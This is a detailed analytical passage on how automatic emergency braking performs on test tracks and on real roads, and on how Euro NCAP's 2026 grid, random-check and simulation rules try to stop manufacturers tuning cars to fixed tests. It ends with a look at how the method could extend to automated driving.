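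IIHS responded with its own night test. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit. Systems have improved since then. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tests cars at 25 mph with an adult dummy crossing at a right angle, according to its *Full Report* (2025). AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that at night, the cars AAA tested in 2019 never avoided the dummy, while those it tested in 2025 avoided it 60 percent of the time. The more favourable Australasian results for darkness fit this trend, although they come from cars on the road by 2023.

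Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) focuses on the remaining 40 percent failure rate, which is high for a simple crossing at a moderate speed.

Clothing can make a larger difference than lighting. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph in the dark towards a crossing adult dummy, varying its clothes and the amount of light on the crossing. The study's all-black outfit was the closest to the black shirt and blue trousers worn by the standard IIHS dummy and the dummy in the ANCAP version of Euro NCAP's test. The table shows how much speed each car lost on average before it reached the dummy.

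| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, unlit road, high beam | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, unlit road, dipped headlights | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux, dipped headlights | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White, 20 lux, dipped headlights | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 20 lux, dipped headlights | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips on limbs, 20 lux, dipped headlights | 0% | 0% | 100% |

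At 20 lux, the level the US government recommends for crossings, the Mazda slowed to about 6 km/h on average for the dummy in black. When the same dummy wore reflective strips on its arms and legs, the car hit it at the full 40 km/h. Road workers wear similar strips to help human drivers recognise a moving person. The CR-V's earlier rating in the IIHS night test, the second-highest available, did not reveal the problem.

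Three cars are too few to show how common this weakness is, and IIHS does not know why the strips interfered with two of the systems. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, so the problem can be solved with current technology. AAA's 2025 tests confirm that the effect differs between cars. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, some cars avoided it more often and others no longer detected it at all.

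### Crashes that AEB was never going to stop

Some crashes lie outside what the system can do at all. The Finnish Crash Data Institute examined fatal crashes involving cars with AEB between 2018 and 2023, and found that the system had started to brake in only 2 of 75. OTI's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) gives reasons for many of the others:

- In 14 crashes, the driver was not at fault and the system could not detect an oncoming vehicle.
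- In 10, the system lacked a function it would have needed. Seven of these involved crossing traffic, two a large animal and one a pedestrian.
- In 8, the driver's own steering or pedal use prevented AEB from acting.
- In 6, the speed was too high or the obstacle was not one the system was designed for.

When AEB prevents a death, the crash never enters a database of fatal crashes, so the sample consists almost entirely of deaths that AEB could not prevent. The sample is useful for finding out why systems fail, but it cannot measure how often they succeed, so these figures do not mean that AEB works 3 percent of the time.

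### What a crash-avoidance score misses

The track tests do not measure how often a car brakes for no reason, yet drivers meet far more harmless situations than dangerous ones. Suppose a car passes 10,000 people a year who come close to its path, and its AEB wrongly brakes for one of them. Suppose also that without AEB the car would hit a pedestrian once in 1,000 years of driving. Even if AEB prevented all of those collisions, it would brake wrongly about 1,000 times for each one it prevented.

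The figures are invented, but they show why a manufacturer might program AEB to wait until a collision is almost certain. Amin and colleagues suggest that such caution could be one reason for the small effect they measured. Euro NCAP requires evidence on false alarms, which helps limit the risk of needless braking. But nobody publishes false braking rates for ordinary driving, so buyers cannot see how each manufacturer has balanced that risk against the risk of braking too late.

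UDV notes that frequent or inappropriate warnings and steering corrections make drivers much less willing to accept a system. Drivers can respond by switching it off. If lane keeping prevents 10 percent of the relevant crashes when it is on, but half of drivers switch it off, researchers will measure only a 5 percent reduction in those crashes.

The US results for lane systems are about that size. In the 2025 PARTS study, cars that only warned about leaving the lane had no significant reduction in crashes where a single car left the road. Cars that also steered back into it had 5 percent fewer. PARTS says low use of the systems probably affects the results, though it could not tell how much of the shortfall was due to this. It cites research finding that drivers use lane keeping less than other driver assistance. Low use should be less of a problem for AEB in Europe, where the law makes it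 hard to leave switched off.

Drivers have more reason to find speed assistance annoying than any other system, because it can be wrong several times in one trip. At the accuracy Euro NCAP measured on its road drives, the system would make four or five errors in the BMW X5 and 16 in the Aion UT on a journey with 50 speed limit changes.

The accuracy figure also counts an error the same whether the car puts the speed limit too low or too high, although the effects differ. If the car puts the limit too low, the driver gets a needless warning, or the cruise control slows the car on a clear motorway because a camera has read a sign on the exit road. These errors encourage drivers to switch the system off. If the car puts the limit too high, it gives no warning while the driver speeds, which removes the system's benefit.

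### Where the gap comes from

No study described here compares the crash rates of cars with high and low Euro NCAP scores for AEB. PARTS has the data to attempt a similar comparison with US ratings, but it releases only anonymous results that combine several manufacturers. According to Amin and colleagues, researchers have made a similar comparison for pedestrian protection, and good scores for the front of the car are associated with better outcomes in real crashes. For AEB, explanations of the gap between track and road performance have to rely on less direct evidence.

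It is well established that AEB performs worse in some conditions the standard tests exclude, at least on snow, ice and curves. But these conditions explain little of the overall gap between test results and road performance for rear-end crashes. In the 2026 PARTS data, 86 percent of the striking cars crashed on a dry road, and only 1.3 percent on snow, slush or ice. If AEB worked as well on snow as on a dry road, the total number of these crashes would hardly change. Darkness matters more for pedestrians because so many of them die at night. Yet in Sweden the reduction for pedestrians was only 20 percent even in daylight.

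A more important cause is probably that real crashes include many types the cars had not been tested for. UDV found that another vehicle cutting in accounted for 9 percent of two-vehicle rear-end crashes among cars without AEB and 20 percent among cars with it. In the pedestrian and cyclist crashes it studied, the share in which the other person crossed at a right angle fell from 33 to 9 percent, while the share in which the car was turning rose from 28 to 58 percent. Euro NCAP introduced the crossing tests in 2016 and 2018, and the turning tests only from 2020.

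The pattern is suggestive, but the group with AEB contains just 12 crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. A larger share of turning crashes also does not mean that AEB makes them more frequent. If 33 of 100 crashes were crossing crashes and 28 were turning crashes, and AEB prevented all the crossing crashes but no others, the turning crashes would make up 42 percent of the remaining 67. With 12 cases, the observed 58 percent is not reliably different from 42 percent. The Finnish cases independently support the same explanation, since crossing and oncoming vehicles account for 21 of the 75 fatal crashes.

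This part of the gap should shrink as newer cars replace those in the studies. Most of the cars studied predate Euro NCAP's junction tests, and none was built for the 2026 requirements. For the same reason, the studies cannot show whether the newer tests work.

Drivers clearly influence the result, but how they do so is less clear. PARTS found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 52 percent for drivers under 25 and by 35 percent for those aged 75 or over. Older drivers may more often encounter situations that AEB handles badly, such as another car moving into the gap ahead, but PARTS calls this speculative. The eight Finnish crashes in which the driver's actions blocked AEB are more direct evidence. On the track, a robot holds the wheel steady and releases the accelerator at the right moment, whereas a frightened driver may swerve or press the wrong pedal.

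The evidence is weakest for the suspicion that manufacturers tune AEB to the published tests. Tuning could explain UDV's finding that benefits appeared first in the scenarios Euro NCAP tested first, but so could Euro NCAP's choice to begin with common and technically manageable situations. Tuning could also explain the failures with reflective strips, since the standard dummies do not wear them. But the Honda also failed to slow for plain black clothing on an unlit road with dipped headlights, which looks more like a generally weak system than one trained on a particular dummy.

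Some dashboards were safe only where the dummy's knees struck, which is a reason to take seriously the suspicion that manufacturers tune cars to the tests. Testing this properly would require pairs of equally difficult runs, with the manufacturer knowing only one run in each pair in advance. A car that did much better in the known runs would have been tuned to them. If it did equally well in both, its remaining failures on the road would have to come from harder conditions, other types of crash or the driver.

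## Testing a range of conditions instead of fixed points

The 2026 scheme publishes far more tests than a laboratory can run. The manufacturer predicts the result of every test, and the laboratory runs a small number that Euro NCAP draws at random. Because any test could be drawn, a manufacturer has to prepare for all of them. Secret tests would be the most direct defence against tuning, but manufacturers need to know in advance what will earn points.

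Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, wants to replace fixed tests with a "domain definition", under which Euro NCAP could test anything between two speeds or two configurations, Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*. For 30 years, van Ratingen said, Euro NCAP had mainly used tests with one speed and one overlap, or a few speeds in one scenario. "We need to step away from those single point optimisations," he told journalists. He said the downside of Euro NCAP is that manufacturers want five stars and design their cars to get them.

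Trials before the change gave him some support. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe testing four cars in variations of the standard tests. They parked a car beside the road, placed traffic cones along the tested car's path, or hid part of the pedestrian behind a stationary cyclist. Some cars that did well in the standard test reacted much worse to such changes. Four cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but the trials show that a good result under one set of conditions can fail to predict results under slightly different ones.

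### From a scenario to a grid

In the scenario with a braking car ahead, Euro NCAP used to run four cases at the same speed and impact location, varying only the following distance and how hard the car ahead braked. The 2026 version combines 11 speeds with seven impact locations in a grid of 77 cells.

In most grids, the rows are the tested car's speeds and the columns are impact locations. In junction scenarios with another vehicle, the columns are the other vehicle's speeds. The grid for crossing cars has 33 cells and covers speeds from 20 to 80 km/h for both cars, excluding pairs in which both are fast. In one cell, the tested car travels at 40 km/h and the crossing car at 30 km/h.

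Each scenario's points have three parts. The table gives the points for crossing cars.

| Part | What it contains | Share of points | Crossing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range | The scenario in its most basic and controlled form | 80% | 6 |
| Extended range | Harder cells, for example with higher speeds or a small overlap | 10% | 0.75 |
| Robustness layers | Variations added to the standard range, such as a faster target, darkness or clutter | 10% | 0.75 |

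The split is the same for scenarios with cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. When the tested car approaches another car from behind, the two overlap by only about a quarter of their width at the most extreme impact locations.

The manufacturer predicts a colour for each cell. At junctions where vehicles cross or turn, the only colours are green for no contact and red for contact. In most other scenarios there are five. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, they work like this:

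| Colour | Impact speed | Credit in the standard range | Accepted when the laboratory checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | 100% | Below 2 km/h |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 75% | Up to 12 km/h |
| Orange | 10–20 km/h | 50% | 8–22 km/h |
| Brown | 20–30 km/h | 25% | 18–32 km/h |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | None | Not checked |

The last column includes the tolerance of 2 km/h. If the manufacturer predicted yellow and the car hits at 11 km/h, the prediction stands. At 13 km/h the prediction fails, and the laboratory records the cell as orange. The tolerance also applies in the other direction, so a cell predicted as orange stays orange if the car hits at 9 km/h.

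Scoring is cruder in the extended range, where every colour except red earns full credit. The manufacturer gets no points if fewer than half of the cells earn credit, and the points rise in steps at half, three quarters and all of the cells. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to make the car do something useful in difficult cells even if it cannot avoid the crash.

### Predictions and random checks

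The manufacturer submits its predictions before testing begins and can support them with simulations. It can also fill in the colours without evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a self-claim. Euro NCAP then draws cells for verification tests, leaving out those the manufacturer predicted as red.

Most scenarios get three checks in the standard range and two in the extended range. Scenarios with a crossing car or motorcycle get five in the standard range and two in the extended range. The total for frontal collisions is 129 track runs, excluding repeats and the head-on scenarios, which laboratories do not normally run.

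Manufacturers still have to prepare for many more cells than the laboratory will check, which is a lot of work. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* counts more than 1,200 test variations for driver assistance in the 2026 scheme, up from around 600, and describes capacity as the main constraint for many development teams. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and benefits if manufacturers worry about this, but a scheme that rewards wide preparation is bound to cost more than one with a few fixed tests.

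### A worked example

Suppose the standard range for crossing cars has 20 cells and is worth 6 points. The manufacturer predicts green for 16 cells and red for four, so it claims 16 ÷ 20 × 6, or 4.8 points. The laboratory then checks five of the 16 green cells, and the final score depends on how many of those five the car passes and on where the predictions came from.

| Checks passed | Predictions from accepted simulations | Self-claimed predictions |
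|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

One failure reduces the claimed score by a fifth, whether or not the manufacturer simulated its results. After two failures, a manufacturer that ran simulations keeps 60 percent of the claimed score, while one that didn't gets nothing. This is the main reason to run simulations, since Euro NCAP also accepts claims without them.

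How well do five checks detect false claims? Suppose a fifth of the green predictions are wrong and the five draws are independent.

- The chance that all five draws hit correct predictions is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is 67 percent.
- The chance of finding exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.
- That leaves 26 percent for finding two or more.

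A false claim is therefore likely to lose a manufacturer some points but fairly unlikely to lose it all of them. An honest manufacturer would have claimed only the four fifths of cells that were really green, worth 3.84 points. With accepted simulations, the overclaiming manufacturer would also average 3.84 points over many draws, because its score falls in proportion to its failures. With self-claims, it would average only 3.15, so exaggerating would lower its score on average.

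The deterrent is much weaker in most scenarios, which have only three checks. In these scenarios, a manufacturer that claims its own score keeps two thirds of it after one failed check and loses all of it after two. If a fifth of its claims are false, it averages 77 percent of what it claimed, compared with 80 percent for an honest manufacturer. Two more checks per scenario would widen that gap considerably but add dozens of track runs for every car.

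A manufacturer can dispute a failure by paying for two more runs, and the car must pass both. This rule is well designed. A car that succeeds in 90 percent of runs in a given cell would pass the check 98 percent of the time, so it would seldom lose points because of an unlucky run. A car that succeeds in only 20 percent of runs would pass 23 percent of the time, so the extra runs would barely help it.

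### Adding disturbances

The grid varies the speed and the impact location but keeps the other conditions fixed. Robustness layers vary those conditions too. Euro NCAP divides them into "decision and control" layers, which laboratories routinely test on the track, and "perception" layers, which they mostly do not. Manufacturers took part in the working group that developed the layers. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues' *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, whose co-authors include engineers from Toyota and Volvo, supports using such layers in pedestrian tests.

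There are five decision and control layers:

| Layer | Example | Result needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person steers and works the accelerator instead of a robot | At least as good as without the layer |
| Target speed | A pedestrian crosses 3 km/h faster | Any colour except red |
| Target acceleration | The car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | Any colour except red |
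| Starting position | A pedestrian starts 25 percent closer to the impact point | Any colour except red |
| Heading | A stationary car stands at an angle of 20 degrees to the lane | At least as good as without the layer |

For the driver input layer, the test driver takes over the steering four seconds before impact and drives in a relaxed way. Because a driver who expects a crash may tense up or steer away, the protocol suggests looking at a phone or the car's screen. Unlike a robot-driven run, this test shows whether ordinary steering and pedal movements cancel the automatic braking.

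The looser requirement for a faster pedestrian makes sense in the hidden-child test. With the car at 40 km/h, a child moving at 8 km/h instead of 5 km/h comes into view 0.95 seconds before impact. That cuts the time left to recognise the child from 0.6 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds. Few cars could avoid that crash, but a good one can still reduce the impact speed.

For each scenario, Euro NCAP draws one of the layers the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory applies it to all the checks in the standard range. If the result is within what the layer allows, a single run confirms both the cell and the layer, so testing the layer adds no track time. If the result is worse, the manufacturer loses the layer for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the run and does the remaining runs without the layer. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as cyclists,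 fails in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

A car can earn points for layers only if it has at least half of the standard-range points in the scenario. Without that condition, a manufacturer could earn credit for a system that performed poorly but consistently.

In the trials that Palao and colleagues describe, changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position generally worsened performance more often than changes to what was visible to the sensors. For some cars, however, a little roadside clutter was enough to reduce performance. The distinction between deciding and perceiving is also not clear-cut. For *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues mounted a production-grade camera and radar on a car and recorded what each detected with and without the layers. Turning the target car at an angle counts as a decision and control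 layer, but the camera detected the turned car less often at 100 to 150 metres and misjudged its distance more at close range.

Darkness had by far the largest effect on the camera and hardly any on the radar. Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting software, a one-time cost, instead of fitting better sensors to every car. This is encouraging for cheap cars, but the study covered only layers that a test track can reproduce, and rain and fog may well require better hardware. In the crossing-car tests, neither sensor usually detected the other car early enough for the researchers to judge the layers' effects.

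### Replacing track runs with simulations

A manufacturer can simulate thousands of runs overnight, including ones that would destroy a test platform, but it is hard to know whether the simulated car behaves like the real one. *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, says that Euro NCAP first accepted simulations for crash protection, starting with sled tests of impacts on the far side of the car. The rules for simulating emergency braking are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025).

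The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own track tests in selected scenarios, such as the approach to a stationary car and an adult crossing from the near side. It sends Euro NCAP a dossier on the model and then simulates the whole grid to produce its predictions. It may not claim results for cells it has not simulated. Euro NCAP then draws the cells to be checked. The manufacturer uploads its simulated data for those cells, the laboratory runs them on the track, and a server compares the two sets of data.

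The comparison has two parts. The first scores how closely the simulated and measured deceleration curves match, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is enough. The second uses the differences in the table.

| Largest permitted difference | Same direction and head-on | Turning | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at which the car starts to brake | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 s |
| Time at which it warns the driver | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
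| Distance left after stopping | 1 m | No limit | No limit |
| Impact speed | 3.6 km/h | 3.6 km/h | 3.6 km/h |

A simulation needs to pass several of these checks, because each one can miss a serious error. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h only just stops in time, and the real car brakes 0.2 seconds later. The real car would travel 2.8 metres further before braking and hit at about 25 km/h, even though the difference in braking time is within the limit. The limit on impact speed would catch this error. In the extended range, however, only the deceleration curves have to match, and the server first shifts them to align the start of braking, so a model that brakes at the wrong time can still pass. All these limits were provisional when Euro NCAP published them in March 2025.

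At least 75 percent of the checks in a group of scenarios, such as all the crossing ones, must meet the criteria. If they do not, the manufacturer may rerun its simulations. If the results still do not match, Euro NCAP treats all predictions in that group as self-claims. In the worked example, a manufacturer that passed three checks out of five would then drop from 2.88 points to zero, and the stricter scoring would also apply to its other crossing scenarios.

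A simulation can therefore predict green for a cell where the car hits the target, and the car then loses points in that scenario. It can also predict the right colour for the wrong reason, for example because the simulated car brakes earlier but less hard than the real one. Curves and timings are compared to find errors of this second kind, because a model that has them is unlikely to be right in the cells nobody checks.

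The option to simulate again is weak because the manufacturer already has the track results and the rules do not require new track runs afterwards. The manufacturer could adjust the model until it reproduces those particular results. Testing a few newly drawn cells on the track after every adjustment would show whether the model had really improved.

A more basic limit is that Euro NCAP lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception" in their simulations. The simulated sensors must have the same positions, viewing angles and range as the real ones, but they recognise every object in view with certainty. The simulation can therefore show how the car reacts to a pedestrian it has recognised, but not that its camera fails to recognise a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, a weakness IIHS found in two of three cars. Euro NCAP's choice is understandable, since a camera in low sun is much harder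 to simulate realistically than brakes and steering. As a result, though, simulation extends the range of tested geometry and timing far more than the range of tested conditions.

### Driving on public roads

Euro NCAP no longer relies on staged situations to test one function, speed-limit information. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires laboratories to check this function by driving at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries. Each country must account for at least a fifth of the distance, and at least a tenth of the total must be at night. In each country, at least 60 percent of the distance must be on motorways, 20 to 30 percent on roads between towns and 5 to 10 percent in towns.

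The laboratory calculates accuracy in two ways, each worth two points. One is the share of the distance over which the car displays the correct limit, which must exceed 80 percent. The other is the share of events that the car handles correctly, with a threshold of 80 percent less an allowance of 10 percent. An event can be a change in the real limit, a change on the display or a sign that the car should ignore, such as a limit for lorries. At normal speeds, the display must change no more than two seconds before or after the real limit does, which is 72 metres at 130 km/h.

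The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a car shows the right limit for 95 km of motorway and then misses all ten changes in 5 km of town. It is right for 95 percent of the distance but handles only one of 11 events correctly. Using the distance measure alone would therefore give a high score to a car that performs poorly in towns, where the limit changes most often.

ETSC welcomed the road drives because speed assistance depends on accurate information about the limit. The drives also mostly prevent manufacturers from tuning a system to the test, since Euro NCAP chooses the route and a manufacturer can prepare only by making the system work on roads in general. However, the drives are less repeatable because roadworks appear and disappear between one car's drive and the next. The laboratory must also know the true limit at every point to score the result.

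Three further points depend on the manufacturer's own dossier rather than on road checks by the laboratory. They cover speed limits that apply only in rain or at certain times, limits without a numbered sign, and electronic signs. The manufacturer has to show that the car gives this information during at least 80 percent of typical driving, normally with data from drives of about 400 km in each area.

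According to Smy, Euro NCAP will extend road testing to other driver assistance systems in 2029, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions. It also plans to use artificial intelligence and road data to create a wider range of test scenarios. Road drives should work well for detecting frequent problems, such as jerky lane keeping or unnecessary warnings.

Test drives are much less useful for assessing emergency braking. A 2,000 km drive will rarely include a situation in which only the car's own braking can prevent a crash, and a test driver who sees a crash coming should intervene rather than wait to find out whether the car brakes. Needless braking is also hard to measure this way. If a car brakes for no reason once every 20,000 km on average, a 2,000 km drive will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. For rare events, Euro NCAP will still have to stage the situation,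 simulate it or use data from many more cars than it can drive itself.

### What still depends on the manufacturer

Manufacturers use data from their own driving to document the layers for rain, fog, low sun and unusual-looking road users, following Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). Laboratories do not test these layers on the track.

The template has fields for the distance driven in different conditions, detection rates and false alarms. Manufacturers may leave fields blank if they lack the information or consider it commercially sensitive, and they do not have to reach any particular detection rate. Euro NCAP assesses whether they have made reasonable efforts to validate the system. It accepts some loss of performance in bad conditions, as long as the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

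For each claim, the manufacturer also supplies at least three video clips of three to five seconds in which the system classifies the road user correctly. Because the manufacturer chooses the clips, they can show that the camera sometimes recognises a cyclist in rain, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails to or whether the car would stop in time. Euro NCAP could get better evidence without any track runs by picking a random day and region and asking for every encounter the fleet had there with a cyclist in the rain.

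Some conditions are poorly suited to track tests. Fog is hard to reproduce consistently, and altered dummies can give misleading results. Perez and colleagues point out that manufacturers train their systems on real people and vehicles, so a system may reject an altered dummy because it no longer looks like a person. Such a failure would be weak evidence of how the system responds to real pedestrians. Some perception layers are easier to stage, including clutter, different obstructions and headlamp glare, and Euro NCAP can order track tests of these if it doubts a claim.

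Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for the layers that rest on manufacturers' evidence, and they call this a transitional arrangement.

For now, the damage to the rating is limited because these layers are worth few points. Robustness layers account for six of the 60 points for frontal collisions, and about 4.3 of those six are for perception layers. Each scenario's share of the six points is split equally among the layers that apply to it. A claim about bad weather is worth a fortieth of a point in the hidden-child test, and such claims are worth about three quarters of a point in total across all the frontal collision scenarios.

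The low value of the robustness points limits how much unreliable claims can affect the rating, but it gives manufacturers little reason to make their cars work in the rain. A car whose automatic braking failed in every wet test would lose less than one point out of 60, and a car with no robustness points could still earn five stars. Euro NCAP expects to give robustness more weight in later versions and to add layers to its low-speed tests in 2029. It should find a more independent source of evidence before it gives the perception layers more weight, or the rating will depend more on data that only the manufacturer has seen in full.

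The "corner cases", for which manufacturers supply simulations or their own track data, raise a similar problem. They include all head-on scenarios, a braking car ahead at more than 100 km/h, a braking motorcycle at more than 80 km/h, and crossing or oncoming vehicles at junctions at more than 60 km/h. Euro NCAP randomly selects the claimed cells that need evidence. The head-on scenarios alone are worth five of the 60 points.

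This evidence is stronger than the video clips because Euro NCAP chooses the cells and receives complete measurements in a standard format. A manufacturer that simulates the fast cases must also simulate the slower ones in the same scenario, where the laboratory can compare the model with the real car. That check is useful for a braking car ahead, where the grid runs continuously from 30 to 130 km/h, but unavailable for head-on collisions, where every cell is a corner case. Euro NCAP reserves the right to run any of these cases itself, but the limits of its moving platforms make this difficult.

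## Which parts of the method carry over to automated driving

Euro NCAP has publicly considered assessing self-driving cars since 2022. Its statements so far put the subject on the timetable but don't set out a test. Much of the existing method would still be useful, because a child running into the road is the same hazard whether a person or the car is driving. But many of the detailed rules are written for a human driver who chooses the speed before an emergency and can step in when the car fails.

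### Euro NCAP's plans so far

Euro NCAP wrote in its 2022 roadmap that it was too early to say whether its assisted driving grades could extend to systems that drive unsupervised and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Very few such systems had a confirmed launch, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping systems defined them broadly. The roadmap suggested that many difficult situations may lie outside the regulation's minimum tests, and that Euro NCAP could use those situations to compare systems with similar functions. Whether this was feasible would depend largely on where each system was allowed to operate.

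Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's technical work in this area, called automated driving a "mid/long-term" target in Connected Automated Driving's undated interview *How SAFE-UP research supports Euro NCAP’s future vehicle safety assessment*. He expected a working group to start later that year. In December 2023, Euro NCAP set its rating thresholds mainly for 2026 to 2028, partly because it could not tell how automated driving would develop. When ETSC published *“Wide differences” in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP*, Euro NCAP was still only monitoring Level 3 systems.

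Euro NCAP has since put automated driving on its agenda. In November 2025, van Ratingen listed automated driving functions under Safe Driving in his outline of the 2029 revision. A month later, driver assistance and automation was the first topic in Richard Schram's talk "Roadmap beyond 2029" at a seminar held by the training company carhs.

Safe Driving is part of the star rating, so automated driving may eventually earn stars instead of a separate grade. These statements don't confirm that or describe a scoring rule. If Euro NCAP gives as much notice as it did for 2026, its board will set the 2029 points around the end of 2026.

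### Scenarios for a car that chooses its own speed

An emergency braking system has to work at whatever speed the driver has chosen. In the hidden-child test, it has 0.43 seconds to recognise the child at 50 km/h and 0.79 seconds at 30 km/h, but the test gives no credit for driving past the parked cars at the lower speed. An automated car chooses its own speed, so passing a row of parked cars at 50 km/h on a street where children play is a mistake even if no child appears.

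The catalogue of scenarios carries over, but each scenario has to start earlier. Most current tests begin about four seconds before impact. To see how an automated car approaches a hazard, a laboratory would have to let it drive freely for perhaps 15 or 20 seconds beforehand. It would also need runs in which no hazard appears, to check that the car doesn't pass only by driving very slowly everywhere. Euro NCAP already reserves the right to stage situations in which emergency braking should not react, and testing an automated car would require many more of them.

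Free driving makes the test much harder to stage. In the crossing-car test, three parked vehicles block the view, and Euro NCAP requires both cars to be on course to reach the collision point within a tenth of a second of each other. If an automated car is due to cover the last 39 metres at 40 km/h but slows to 35 km/h because of the blocked view, it arrives half a second late. By then a crossing car at 30 km/h is about four metres further on, and the two may miss each other. If the automated car slowed before the measured part of the run, the present rules would make the run invalid, even though slowing was the right decision.

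One solution is to let the target adjust its speed in response to the automated car until a fixed moment, perhaps three seconds before they would meet. After that it should hold its speed, because a pedestrian who changes speed in order to be hit is not a realistic hazard.

Researchers would also have to choose scenarios differently. They ranked the current ones using crashes by human drivers, many of whom were distracted, tired or drunk. An automated car might instead stop in a fast lane because of a plastic bag or respond wrongly to a police officer's hand signals. Crash records contain few such cases, so researchers would need incident reports from automated cars already on the road. They would also have to count crashes in which an automated car stops for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind, a scenario the frontal collision protocol doesn't include.

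### Soft targets and the test track

Soft targets need the least change, since the laboratory can run an automated car into them as safely as any other car. The track around them is a bigger problem, because Euro NCAP keeps it as empty as possible. In tests where the car approaches another from behind, Euro NCAP allows no lane markings parallel to the car's path within three metres on either side. A system that needs lane markings would not switch on there, and one that relies on a detailed map might not switch on at any track its developer had not mapped.

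To test an automated driving system, the laboratory has to reproduce enough of its operational design domain for the system to work, including markings, signs and probably other traffic. These additions make the test more realistic but somewhat less repeatable, since each added object can affect the result. When a car brakes for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty track, its software doesn't have to account for a cyclist alongside or a van close behind. An automated car's hardest decisions often involve several road users at once, so the laboratory would need to coordinate several moving targets.

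Motorway speeds are also difficult, because the fastest runs with a braking car or motorcycle ahead are corner cases that laboratories do not normally stage. UN rules now allow automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. Collisions would do the most harm at the top of that range, but an assessor would have to rely on simulations and the manufacturer's own data there.

### Random checks and known failures

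Random checks would be at least as valuable for automated cars. However, the present draw excludes cells that the manufacturer predicts will be red, the worst result. This is reasonable when a driver is responsible for braking, because the manufacturer gives up the points for those cells and a test would only confirm the expected failure. But in an automated car, a red cell within the operational design domain is a situation in which neither the car nor the driver is expected to prevent a serious crash.

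For each such cell, the manufacturer should therefore have to either restrict the system so that the situation lies outside its domain or show that no competent driver would have avoided the crash. Partial credit should depend on the same standard. An emergency braking system that hits a motorcycle at 10 km/h instead of 60 has helped the driver a great deal, and it earns 75 percent of the credit. An automated car that does the same has caused a crash, unless the crash was unavoidable.

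UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, defines that boundary for a vehicle that cuts in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is longer than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The TTC applies at the moment when the other vehicle is 30 cm past the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The first term is the latest point at which a car braking at 6 m/s² can lose its excess speed, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the limit is 1.51 seconds.

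A consumer test could apply Euro NCAP's idea of testing beyond the legal minimum by using cut-ins with a shorter TTC. On a dry road, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² with the same delay could avoid a crash at a TTC as low as 1.12 seconds. Every legally approved car should pass at 1.6 seconds, and almost none could avoid the crash by braking at 0.9 seconds. Varying the TTC between about 1.1 and 1.5 seconds could therefore separate good systems from those that only just comply. The test should also measure how hard the car brakes, because a car that anticipates the cut-in has less need to brake at its limit.

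### Simulation without perfect perception

The combination of simulation and track checks also carries over, and automated driving needs it more because the number of possible situations is much larger. But the present rules allow simulations to assume perfect perception. Palao said in the interview with Connected Automated Driving that the systems Euro NCAP tests react correctly in a high share of track scenarios on average, but in a low share of real ones. He wanted to know which conditions interfere with perception, including the car's own motion before the collision. Simulations that assume perfect perception leave out this weakness, and in automated driving no driver is watching the road to compensate for it.

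Developers would have to simulate missed and mistaken detections too. They could take the error rates from recorded drives, for instance by measuring how often the camera loses a cyclist in rain and for how long. The assessor could then choose some recordings at random and check that the simulated sensors make similar errors. This is much harder than checking whether a simulated car brakes like the real one.

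The simulated traffic must also react. In an emergency braking test, the target follows a fixed script whatever the car does. When an automated car merges onto a motorway, the driver behind may make room, hold speed or accelerate to close the gap. An aggressive car will look safe if the simulated drivers always give way, and a good car will seem unable to merge if they never do. The assessor therefore has to check the model of other people's behaviour as well as the model of the car.

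### Grades, thresholds and changing software

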